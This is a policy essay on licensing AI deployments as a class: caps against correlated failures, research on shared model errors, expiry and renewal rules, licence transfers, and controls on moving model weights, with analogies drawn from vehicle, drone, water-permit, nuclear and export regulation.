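A class of deployments can be dangerous because of its size, even if each deployment passes every exclusion and eligibility check. The wetlands test guards against small harms that add up, but with AI the bigger worry is correlated failure, in which many deployments fail at once because they share a model or a safeguard. A cap on the number of deployments limits how many can fail together.

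### Ten failures or ten thousand

If a class licence covers 10,000 deployments and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure in a year, the expected number of failures that year is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3, so a year with 20 failures would be unusual and a year with 50 would be practically impossible.

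Now suppose that the only possible cause is one flaw in a model they all use. The expected number of failures is still 10 a year, but no deployment fails in 999 years out of 1,000, and all 10,000 fail in the other year. The standard deviation is about 316. An official who examined a single deployment would find the same 1-in-1,000 risk in both cases.

Most real classes would fall in between. If N deployments each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]). A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 32, so even a small correlation matters in a large class.

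A cap of 500 deployments cuts the number that can fail with one model from 10,000 to 500. The effect on total risk depends on what happens to the other 9,500 deployments. If they move to 19 other models, 500 to each, and the models fail independently, the expected number of failed deployments is still 10 a year. The chance that at least one model fails in a given year rises from 0.1% to about 2%, but each failure affects only 500 deployments. The cap reduces expected harm if harm grows faster than the number of deployments that fail together. For example, patients can go elsewhere if prescription checkers fail in 500 pharmacies, but not if they fail in all 10,000 at once.

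### How often different models make the same mistake

Copies of one model make almost all the same errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found an error correlation of about 1 between repeated samples of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten forecasting agents using the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group got 67.6% of questions right, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone.

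It is less clear how much a regulator gains by pushing deployments onto another company's model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

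Models can agree more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers tempt all of them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for this by using the other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They still found agreement above chance. They also measured how similar two models were by how well a file-compression program compressed their answers together. Excess agreement, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar.

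Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined leading models that judge other models' answers, and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between judges from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Changing the model helped more among small models estimating quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.906 within one model and 0.591 between different models, but 30 different models were still equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones.

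Mixing models can still help. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a million random tests on 48 programs that AI agents had written to the same specification. Many failures coincided, often where the specification was hard or ambiguous, but a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. On legal questions, however, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, against 90.5% for the best single model, because the models that failed tended to give the same wrong answer.

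These studies measure wrong answers on tests, which are far more common than serious failures in use. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) also shows that the amount of excess agreement depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one includes. Hard questions probably explain much of the overlap between companies, whereas a corrupted update might affect only one developer's customers. Serious failures could therefore be less correlated between companies than test answers are. This reasoning does not apply to copies of the same model. A regulator should count all deployments of one model version together, and treat different models as only partly independent.

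### Caps on driverless cars and drones

US vehicle law limits the number of vehicles sold under some exemptions. Part 555 of the federal vehicle rules lets a manufacturer sell vehicles that don't meet a safety standard, such as cars without steering wheels. *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists four grounds for an exemption. Three allow up to 2,500 vehicles a year for at most two years. The fourth, financial hardship, is open only to firms that made fewer than 10,000 vehicles in their most recent year, and the exemption lasts up to three years. NHTSA decides each application after public comment, so an exemption is an individual licence with a cap.

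In July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, an exemption for up to 2,500 robotaxis a year over two years, as it announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reports that Zoox had recently recalled its software over driving in heavy smoke. A fault like that can affect every car running the software, so the cap limits how many cars one fault can affect. But the cap applies to each manufacturer separately, so if two manufacturers bought the same driving software, each could build 2,500 cars a year with the same fault.

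The cap may not last. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* describes a draft from Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, that would raise the cap to 90,000 vehicles a year. But the vehicle legislation his committee had passed by June contained no major provisions on autonomous vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). NHTSA is also rewriting the safety standards, and expects that this may make individual exemptions unnecessary. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that in the autumn NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for manual turn signals in vehicles driven only by software.

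In 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules called Part 108 for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes two routes to approval. An operating permit would cover lower-risk work such as package delivery, with limits on drone weight, fleet size and the population density below. An operator who wanted a larger fleet would need an operating certificate, which would involve a closer review.

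The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, and its contents were not public at that point (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still going on in early December, shortly before the deadline (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final fleet limits may therefore differ from the proposed ones.

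Part 108 is the better template for a class licence because an operator that outgrows its permit can apply for a certificate, whereas a manufacturer that reaches 2,500 cars under Part 555 has to stop, however good its record. An AI regulator could likewise allow the first 500 deployments of a model under the class licence and require individual review from the 501st. Reviewers would then spend their time on the most widely used models.

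### What to count when the product is software

A car is easy to count. A "deployment" may be one shop's help desk or an app with 100 million users, so a cap of 500 deployments could allow almost any amount of harm. A regulator has at least four other units to choose from:

| Unit | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harm through words, such as bad medical advice | Agents with no outside users; people with several accounts |
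| Running copies | Agents that each do one job at a time | One copy may serve many people, and the number changes by the minute |
| Actions, such as payments or emails | Harm to money, records and computers | Someone has to log every action and decide what counts as one |
| Compute | A developer that hosts the model can already measure it | Longer thinking uses more compute without reaching more people |

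I would count actions for agents and users for chatbots. Compute is useful mainly as a cross-check, because a developer can compare it with what a deployer reports.

Limiting actions instead of deployments can also make room for more firms. Suppose 10,000 shops each use a refund assistant that may pay out up to $1,000 a day. If someone exploits a flaw that all the assistants share, the shops could lose $10 million in a day. A cap of 500 shops would cut that to $500,000, but so would admitting all 10,000 and limiting each to $50 a day. A shop that rarely gives refunds would prefer the lower limit to exclusion.

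Whatever unit a cap uses, it has to count together all deployments that could fail from the same cause. If a regulator issues 20 class licences, each with a cap of 500, and every deployment runs on the same model, all 10,000 can still fail together. The cap therefore needs to apply across licences, which requires a current list of which deployments use which model. A developer that hosts its own model could keep that list and refuse deployments beyond the cap. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, so a cap on one would depend on deployers registering honestly.

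### Raising a cap as the record grows

A regulator that starts with a low cap will want a rule for raising it. After a year with 500 deployments and no serious failures, the 95% upper limit on the yearly failure rate is about 0.6%, if failures are independent. That is six times the claimed rate of 1 in 1,000. Bringing the upper limit down to the claimed rate would take about 3,000 deployment-years without a serious failure, or six years with 500 deployments. If the cap doubled each year, from 500 to 1,000 and then 2,000, the class would accumulate 3,500 deployment-years in three years.

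The rule for raising the cap should allow for some failures, though, because a product exactly as safe as claimed has only about a 3% chance of getting through 3,500 deployment-years without one (0.999^3,500). Such a product would have 3.5 failures on average and more than eight only about 1% of the time, so it would be sensible to stop raising the cap if there are more than eight.

A good record is much less informative about shared causes of failure, which are the main reason for the cap. If one flaw can make every deployment fail at once, 500 deployments running for a year amount to one trial. Even a flaw with a 1-in-10 chance of striking each year has a 73% chance of not striking for three years. Before raising the cap, the regulator should also require evidence from deliberate tests. For instance, the developer might let outsiders attack the shared safeguard, or show how quickly it can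 return every deployment to an earlier version.

NHTSA keeps the number of vehicles fixed but can widen the conditions on their use. Its guidance describes "operational authorizations", which set the terms on which exempted vehicles may operate. A manufacturer starts under an initial authorisation and can later ask to add places or vehicle capabilities. NHTSA applied this arrangement to the Zoox exemption and will put each authorisation in a public file. An AI regulator could do the same, for instance by letting 500 agents read records in the first year and change them in the second. When agents gain a new ability, however, their track record counts for less, because a year of reading records is weak evidence about how they will change them.

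### What a cap costs

The most obvious drawback of a cap is losing the benefits of the deployments it excludes. Suppose each deployment is worth $20,000 a year to its users. Keeping out 9,500 of the 10,000 deployments forgoes $190 million a year and prevents an expected 9.5 failures, so it is worthwhile only if a failure does more than $20 million of damage on average. A failure at a shop's help desk would do far less damage than that. The case for a cap is stronger where simultaneous failures do much more damage than the same number spread over time.

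The benefits lost to a cap may include safety. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) quotes Representative Gus Bilirakis defending driverless cars as a way to save lives by reducing human error. If he is right, a cap on robotaxis leaves more people in human-driven cars, which are riskier.

A cap can also lead deployers to use worse models. If the 9,500 excluded deployments move to a model with a 1-in-500 failure rate, the expected number of failures rises from 10 to 19.5. Kim and colleagues found a similar tension when they simulated a job market in which employers used language models to rank applicants. Employers hired the best-suited people when they used the newest models, even though those models' choices were more alike than random selections would be.

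Deployers may not strike the right balance on their own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still make society worse off, because the failures coincide. Each pharmacy reasonably picks the most accurate checker without considering what happens if every other pharmacy does the same. A cap is one way to make deployers take this into account, but a fee that rises with the number of deployments on a model would do so without excluding anyone.

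The other main objection is that caps favour whoever arrives first. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) described the Zoox exemption as picking a front-runner. The Part 555 cap applies to each manufacturer separately, so Zoox's vehicles take no places from a rival. Zoox's advantage is that it already has approval, in a process that the US transport department described in June 2025 as "rightly criticized for taking years" (NHTSA). Part 555 can also burden a newcomer. Zoox needed the exemption because its cars have no steering wheel or pedals, while Waymo, which dominates the market, could run its existing fleet without an exemption.

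If all deployers under a class licence shared one cap, those who registered early would have a large advantage. With a cap of 500, the first 500 deployers would only have to fill out a form, while the next would face individual review even if its product were safer. Large firms might also register deployments they didn't need yet, to keep the places from competitors. The regulator could allot places by lottery, limit how many one firm may hold, or cancel those that nobody uses within, say, three months. It could also review the model once when the class reaches its cap and then raise the cap for everyone, so that the 501st deployer doesn't have to pay for the whole review when the others benefit too.

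## Expiry, renewal and the ban on passing a licence on

A cap and an end date limit how many deployments a mistaken permission can reach and how long it can last. Most of the AI proposals described earlier have neither an end date nor a rule on whether a product's buyer also gets the seller's permission.

### What an end date makes people do

A permission with an end date lapses unless the regulator makes the case for keeping it, rather than continuing until somebody makes the case for changing it. The Army Corps of Engineers had to justify its nationwide permits again in 2026 because they were due to expire, and it dropped the one for fish farming.

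The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states run a separate Clean Water Act programme for pollution discharges. Section 402 of the Act, as reproduced on EPA's website, requires state programmes to issue permits for fixed terms of at most five years, and eCFR's *Duration of permits* repeats the limit in the federal rules. The regulator may choose a shorter term but cannot extend a permit past five years by modifying it, according to the fuller text in J. J. Keller's *Duration of permits*.

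After the regulator renews a general permit, each site already under it must file a new notice of intent, a form stating that it will operate under the permit. In EPA (2018), the deadline is the date the new permit takes effect plus a filing period. If the permit took effect on 1 March and the filing period were 90 days, these sites would have until 30 May.

An AI register needs outdated entries cleared out more than a factory register does, because a shop can switch off its AI help desk without telling anyone. If the shop never has to refile, the regulator will keep sending it warnings about faulty models for years.

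### When the regulator is late

Regulators often miss their own deadlines, so a fixed-term licence needs a rule for late renewals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuation of expiring permits* (2010), if the holder of an EPA permit applied in time for a new one and the agency failed to issue it through no fault of the holder, the old conditions stay in force until the new permit takes effect. For most existing holders, "in time" means 180 days before expiry, according to vLex's *Application For a Permit*.

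An EPA general permit for stormwater from industrial sites expired on 28 February 2026, before the agency had a replacement ready. The old permit remained in force for operators it already covered, but it did not cover plants that opened in March.

Once a state has taken over permitting, an expired EPA permit continues only if state law allows it. Otherwise, according to the version of the rule in FindLaw's *Continuation of expiring permits*, the operator has no permit until the state issues one, even if it filed everything on time.

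When a renewal is late, letting the old permit continue leaves the public with out-of-date conditions, while letting it lapse forces law-abiding operators to stop or break the law. The harm to the public could be much greater with AI, because products may have changed a lot since the regulator studied them. The stormwater case suggests a compromise in which existing deployments could continue on their current model versions while the class stays closed to newcomers. The extension should also end after perhaps six months, or an understaffed regulator could turn a one-year term into a five-year one by doing nothing.

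Users who break the rules may lose the benefit of the delay. According to the copy of the same regulation at CustomsMobile, EPA may, among other measures, refuse them the new permit, and the activity then has to stop.

### Reviews that start with an event

Any end date is a guess about when a permission will become unsafe. A licence can also name an event that reopens it early. Inland Steel had a three-year discharge permit, dating from 1976, for its plant on Lake Michigan. OpenJurist's *Inland Steel Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* quotes a clause that required the regulator to revise the permit if the government set a stricter standard for a toxic pollutant in the plant's discharge.

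Nobody had to decide whether the plant was dangerous before that clause took effect, because it was enough to compare two published limits. A class licence for AI could have triggers that are almost as mechanical:

- a model in the class passes a stated score on a named test,
- the developer withdraws the version that the regulator reviewed,
- one incident causes more than a stated amount of damage, or
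- registrations reach the cap.

Reopening a permit takes time. Under the procedure in J. J. Keller's *Modification, revocation and reissuance, or termination of permits*, an official who tentatively decides to modify a permit must first prepare a draft with the proposed changes. An AI licence should therefore specify what happens during the review. The simplest rule is to admit nobody new to the class until the review ends.

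### Three timetables

| | US general permits for discharges | EU AI Act certificates | UK staged authorisation (recommended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | Every site that fits | One provider, for one system | One product at a time |
| Longest term | Five years | Five years for AI in regulated products, four for listed high-risk uses | Depends on evidence |
| How it continues | New permit and new notices | Reassessment | Good results in real use |

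Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits how long certificates last and allows extensions of the same length after a reassessment. But only systems assessed by an outside body have certificates. The Act sets no end date for the self-assessments that cover most of the listed uses. A hiring tool can therefore stay on sale for ten years without being reassessed, unless someone substantially modifies it or an authority intervenes.

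The UK may tie the authorisation of healthcare AI to evidence instead of dates. A commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in 2025 reported on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's plan to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, then get a fuller authorisation after it is shown to be safe and to work well in real use.

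The first stage might run through hospitals and clinics that can show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls while they gather evidence, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission's reason, quoted by HTN, is that existing rules suit products that are "more static and easier to reliably assess at a single point in ...". Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that the recommendations also include a power to remove products that stop working effectively after authorisation.

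The commission also found that many manufacturers already use a lighter path, similar to a class licence with registration, by declaring their own AI products to be in the lowest-risk class of medical device. HTN reports that this has left limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits, and that the commission thinks some of them may need more than self-registration before anyone uses them.

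The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). This commits it to rather little on staged authorisation. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) says that the MHRA has promised to explore the idea, that no law changes immediately, and that a detailed plan should follow by spring 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) explains that a health bill would allow for a future system in which the MHRA licenses devices itself instead of relying on outside bodies. That would help with staged authorisation, since somebody has to decide when a product moves up a stage.

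The press release gives no length for the supervised stage. A good product could be stuck there if hospitals gather evidence slowly. The maker of a mediocre one might prefer to stay, because it could keep selling the product without facing the harder test. An end date would address both problems. For instance, the first stage could close after 18 months unless the MHRA has promoted the product or extended its trial and given reasons.

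### Five years of AI progress

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of task they can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. Its main figure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

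If the doubling time is d months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over a term of t months. With d = 4:

| Term | Doublings | Growth | What a one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 8-fold | One working day |
| 2 years | 6 | 64-fold | Eight working days |
| 4 years | 12 | 4,096-fold | About two years' work |
| 5 years | 15 | 32,768-fold | About 16 years' work |

This calculation extends a trend and is not a forecast. The trend might slow, and it is already hard to check because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

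The five-year figure also depends heavily on the doubling time. At 4.2 months it falls to about 20,000-fold. At seven months, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, it falls to about 380-fold. Over one year, the same range of doubling times gives three- to eightfold growth. A regulator therefore has some idea of what a one-year licence will cover when it expires, but almost none for a five-year licence.

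The growth applies to the best models available, so a help desk that stays on the version the regulator reviewed doesn't become more capable. The mismatch is worst for a class that lets deployers move to newer models during the term. Even a fixed version becomes riskier in one respect, though, because attackers will have better tools for getting round its safeguards.

An event trigger could track the trend without anyone having to predict it. Suppose a review started whenever the best model in the class could handle tasks four times as long as at the last review. Reviews would then come every eight months if task length doubled every four months, and every 14 months if it doubled every seven. But a test can run out of hard tasks, and the trigger would then stop working just when models were improving fastest, so the licence still needs a date as a backstop.

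### What short terms cost

Frequent renewal reduces the time a class licence saves. The hypothetical regulator described earlier needed 24,000 hours to write one licence and admit 20,000 deployments, which three reviewers could do over a five-year licence. If each renewal takes 2,000 hours of rewriting and another hour per deployment, five one-year terms take 24,000 + 4 × 22,000 = 112,000 hours, enough work for 14 reviewers over the same five years.

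Most of the extra work is rechecking entrants. If officials looked at only one refiled form in ten and left the rest to software, the five one-year terms would take 40,000 hours, or five reviewers. Reviewing every deployment individually once would take 800,000 hours.

The time it takes to reissue a licence is a tighter constraint than the hours of work involved. The Corps took about seven months to finalise its proposed permits. A regulator on the same schedule would have to propose the replacement for a one-year licence about five months after issuing it, with very little experience to learn from.

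Splitting the licence in two would avoid this. The general conditions and exclusions could last several years and go through full public comment. The list of model versions that deployers may use could expire every year and be renewed through a shorter procedure. A court might object that the most important decisions are made in the list, so the statute would have to authorise the shorter procedure explicitly.

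Whether one-year licences deter investment, as firms will claim, depends on how likely refusal is at renewal. A firm that spends $200,000 building a product and expects to earn $100,000 a year from it for five years would take in $500,000 under a secure five-year licence. With one-year licences and a 10% chance of refusal at each renewal, its expected income is about $410,000. At 30% it is about $277,000, and at 50% about $194,000, which is less than the firm spent. These figures overstate the loss, because a firm that lost its cover could apply for an individual licence instead of closing.

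Short terms are tolerable when renewal is predictable. The regulator can help by publishing in advance the findings that would make it refuse renewal, and by giving existing users several months to leave a class it closes.

### Why permission stays with its holder

A licence can also quickly stop being justified if somebody else takes over the firm that holds it. The regulator checked one firm's security, record and insurance, and those checks don't cover the next owner. If licences were for sale, a firm that had failed the checks could buy one from a firm that had passed. The GAO investigators who got radioactive-materials licences for companies that existed only on paper could have sold them on.

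Two old US statutes restrict licence transfers in similar words. Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to transfer a nuclear licence, directly or indirectly, unless the NRC has obtained full information, found that the transfer complies with the Act, and consented in writing. Under section 310(d) of the Communications Act, a radio station's licence can be transferred only if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finds that the transfer serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". The FCC may not reject the proposed buyer because a different buyer would be better.

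The NRC's test is the better model for AI because a regulator can judge from evidence whether the buyer can meet the safety conditions. A "public interest" test leaves room for almost any objection, including political ones.

### Mergers, asset sales and insolvency

In many takeovers, the buyer acquires the shares of the company that holds the licence, and the company remains the holder under new management. A rule against transferring licences would not apply, so both statutes also cover a transfer of control over the holder.

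In a sale of assets, the buyer acquires the product but not the company, so the licence stays with the seller and the buyer has no licence to run the product. Section 122.61 of the federal rules for discharge permits allows a quick transfer in this situation. The seller gives the regulator at least 30 days' notice, and the two sides sign an agreement that sets the date on which responsibility and liability pass to the buyer. The permit then transfers automatically unless the regulator objects. This would suit medium-risk AI uses, where requiring written consent for every small sale would overwhelm the regulator.

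Both statutes cover involuntary transfers, so a trustee who takes over a bankrupt licence holder also needs consent. But bankruptcy law can also limit the regulator's power to revoke a licence. NextWave, a wireless company, won radio licences at auction in 1996 with bids of about $4.7 billion, and went bankrupt before paying most of the money. The FCC cancelled the licences, but the Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 2003 because the bankruptcy code stops an agency from revoking a licence merely because the holder failed to pay a debt that bankruptcy can discharge.

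An AI regulator would have a stronger case if it acted on safety grounds, for example because an insolvent deployer had dismissed the people who read its error reports. A sensible default would let the trustee keep an existing deployment running unchanged for a short period, with no new tools or customers. The trustee works for the creditors and will tend to favour the highest bidder, so the regulator should vet that bidder before the sale closes.

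### Two purchases of 2026

SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, bought Cursor, the company behind a popular AI coding tool. Suppose Cursor had held a licence for agents that write and run code. If the licence only banned transfers, the sale would not have breached it, because Cursor would still have been the holder. Under the nuclear wording, SpaceX would have needed consent before taking control. The regulator could have asked who would be able to see customers' code and whether the security team would stay.

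No regulator had to respond when SpaceX acquired Cursor, but OpenAI, which supplied Cursor with models, chose to. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. A developer that hosts its model can enforce something like a consent rule this way, by contract. But OpenAI competes with the new owner, so its decision is poor evidence about whether the purchase made Cursor less safe. Losing access to a model can also end a deployment's cover by itself if the class is limited to particular model versions.

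Nvidia confirmed in September that it is buying Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open, as The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). Nvidia would probably pass a check on security and finances easily. Its promise is more about competition than safety, so a test like the NRC's would give a regulator little reason to enforce it. With a test like the FCC's, the regulator could make the promise a condition of consent, which is the best argument for the broader test.

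Consent would also cover only what Hugging Face runs itself. People who had already downloaded models would keep their own copies and permissions, whoever owned the site.

### When the buyer can simply register

Under a class licence, a buyer usually doesn't need the seller's permit, because it can register in its own name on the day of the sale. This is reasonable for a help desk that answers questions about orders. The class depends on what the product does, which the sale hasn't changed, and a consent procedure would only add delay.

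The NRC covers some factory gauges that contain radioactive material under a general licence, its term for a class licence. If a factory is sold and the gauge stays in use where it is, the buyer comes under the general licence too. The NRC doesn't vet the buyer first, but the seller must report the transfer within 30 days, so the NRC knows who has the gauge.

Registering a new company defeats the ban on passing a licence on when the permission depends on the holder's past. For example, if a deployer's refund assistants had caused three incidents and it was about to face a call-in, its owner could form a new company, sell it the product for a dollar and register again. The new company would have no incidents and no call-in pending. An owner whom the regulator had barred could do the same. Under a staged scheme, if a newcomer could buy a firm that had earned the right to change records, it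 could skip the stage in which agents only read them.

The regulator can prevent most of this by attaching the history to the product as well as to the firm. The new holder would state on the registration form who ran the deployment before and who owns the new holder. Any incidents, pending call-ins and reserved places under a cap would carry over. Permissions that a firm earned through its record would drop back a stage until the regulator had reviewed the new owner. None of this is possible with automatic cover, so a class whose conditions depend on the holder's record should require registration.

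## Transfers of model weights

When a firm sells a licensed product, the regulator can find out who runs it now. Model weights are harder to track because they are files, which are easy to copy. The sender usually keeps a copy after a transfer, and the recipient can send copies to others. A class licence therefore needs separate rules on where the weights may go.

### Six ways weights can move

| Kind of transfer | Who has a copy afterwards | Who can withdraw or repair the model |
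|---|---|---|
| Copying to the holder's own servers | The holder | The holder |
| Hosting with a cloud provider | The holder, on the provider's machines | The holder; the provider can also switch it off |
| Installing at a customer's site | The holder and the customer | The customer, and the holder if it keeps remote control |
| Sale | The buyer, and the seller unless it deletes its copy | The buyer |
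| Publication | Anyone who downloads it | Each user, for that user's copy only |
| Theft | The holder and the thief | Nobody, for the thief's copy |

A developer's control over copies of its model matters most when somebody finds a flaw. A developer that hosts its own model can replace it once, and every deployment gets the fix the same day. If it has installed the model at 300 customers' sites, it has to persuade each customer to update, and if one in ten doesn't, 30 faulty copies stay in use. If it has published the weights, it can upload a better version, but it can't delete the old one from other people's computers.

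Hosting a model in the cloud adds people who could steal the weights file, because another company's staff maintain the machines, but the holder can still change or delete it. Installing a model at a customer's site is riskier. The developer can keep some control, for example with software that stops working unless it contacts the developer every week, but a customer that gains access to the weights file itself can run it on other software and avoid the control.

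Theft of weights is harder to notice than theft of an object because the original stays where it was. The holder might not find out for months.

### Reporting each transfer to the regulator

The NRC's general licence for gauges, open to firms, hospitals, laboratories and government agencies, covers each device as it passes from one holder to the next. Under 10 CFR 31.5 (eCFR, *Certain detecting, measuring, gauging, or controlling devices*), the device must come from an individually licensed supplier or, in a few permitted ways, from an earlier user. The supplier must give the recipient a copy of the general licence before handing over the device, according to the supplier rules on FindLaw. The supplier also sends the NRC a quarterly report of who received which devices.

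A user who no longer wants the gauge normally has to send it to someone whose individual licence covers it. Within 30 days, the user reports

- the manufacturer, model number and serial number,
- the recipient's name, address and licence number, and
- the date of the transfer.

Apart from the factory sale mentioned earlier, a firm can transfer a gauge to another firm under the general licence only if an intermediary is storing it, in its original container, at the place where it will first be used. Users may not abandon a gauge, must report its theft or loss, and in most cases may not keep it idle for more than two years. Users with stronger radioactive sources must also register every year, after physically checking each device and its label.

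For AI, the equivalent rule would let a holder send weights only to a firm that already had permission to hold them, and would require a report naming the model version, the recipient and the date. It is harder to create an equivalent of the serial number. A developer can identify a file by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents, but every exact copy has the same hash, and altering a single weight changes it. A developer can use the hash to tell which model a firm received, but not which of 300 copies leaked. To trace the leak, the developer would have to make each copy slightly different.

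Thirty days is also too long a deadline for reporting a transfer of model weights. A gauge can only be in one place, but a firm that received weights could send out dozens of copies before the regulator heard about the first. An automatic report on the day of the transfer would cost little. The sender should also look up the recipient in the regulator's own records, because GAO investigators fooled sellers of radioactive material with forged licences.

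### Approval before each transfer

Reporting after the fact is too weak if a single bad transfer could cause a disaster. The United States requires approval in advance for "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Two agencies run the programme: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service. eCFR's *Transfers* contains the Agriculture Department's version of the rule, which works as follows:

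1. The sender and the recipient must each have a registration that covers the particular agent. Some senders are exempt.
2. One of the agencies receives a form describing the transfer and decides whether to authorise it.
3. Someone with government approval to handle select agents packs the shipment, and another approved person receives it.
4. The recipient returns the completed form within two business days of receipt.
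5. If the package is more than 48 hours late, or has enough damage that the agent may have escaped, the recipient tells the agency immediately.

An authorisation lasts 30 days but becomes void immediately if any fact supporting it changes, such as the recipient's registration. For a sample used to test a laboratory's competence, the sender only has to notify the agency seven days ahead. The health department's version of the rule, on FindLaw, exempts transfers within one organisation if the same registration covers both sender and recipient.

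An AI regulator could copy that last exemption to let a developer move weights freely between its own servers. The registration would have to list the data centres, including any that belong to a cloud provider. Otherwise "the same organisation" could cover a rented machine anywhere in the world.

The rule that an authorisation lapses when the facts change would also work well. Approval to install a model at a laboratory would end if the laboratory failed a security test or changed owners before the weights arrived. But the 48-hour alarm wouldn't help much, because it depends on someone noticing that a package is missing, and copying a file leaves the original in place.

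Approval also requires inspectors, because a form contains only the recipient's own claims about its security. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* reports 196 inspections that year.

Repairs would be the main burden for AI, since repairing a copy at a customer's site means sending new weights. Suppose customers install 2,000 copies and each approval takes five hours. The first round takes 10,000 hours, about a year's work for six reviewers. If the developer updates the model monthly and each update needs approval, the work rises to 120,000 hours a year, enough for 75 reviewers. Customers would also run faulty versions while they waited. An approval should therefore cover the recipient and later repairs to the same model for a fixed period, as long as the developer has tested each repair.

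### Permission by destination

A regulator can also decide in advance which destinations are acceptable. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, did this in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private).

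The controlled weights had their own entry in the export list, 4E091. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover models with published weights. According to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), it also did not cover closed models that used less computing than it would take to match the most capable published model.

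Exporting controlled weights to any country required a licence, and so did passing them on once they were abroad. A firm could avoid applying by using an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which worked much like a class licence. It had three conditions for weights:

- the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 listed places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan,
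- the recipient was located outside Macau and a group of countries that includes China, and
- the facility storing the weights met set security standards.

Users with headquarters anywhere else needed an individual licence, and BIS would start from a presumption that it should refuse.

The security standards are the most reusable part. Facilities had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet staff who could enter unescorted, and get an outside assessor's certification every year. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the facility had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface. Copying a hypothetical one-terabyte model file in six months would take a speed of about 63 kilobytes per second, far slower than an ordinary home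 internet connection.

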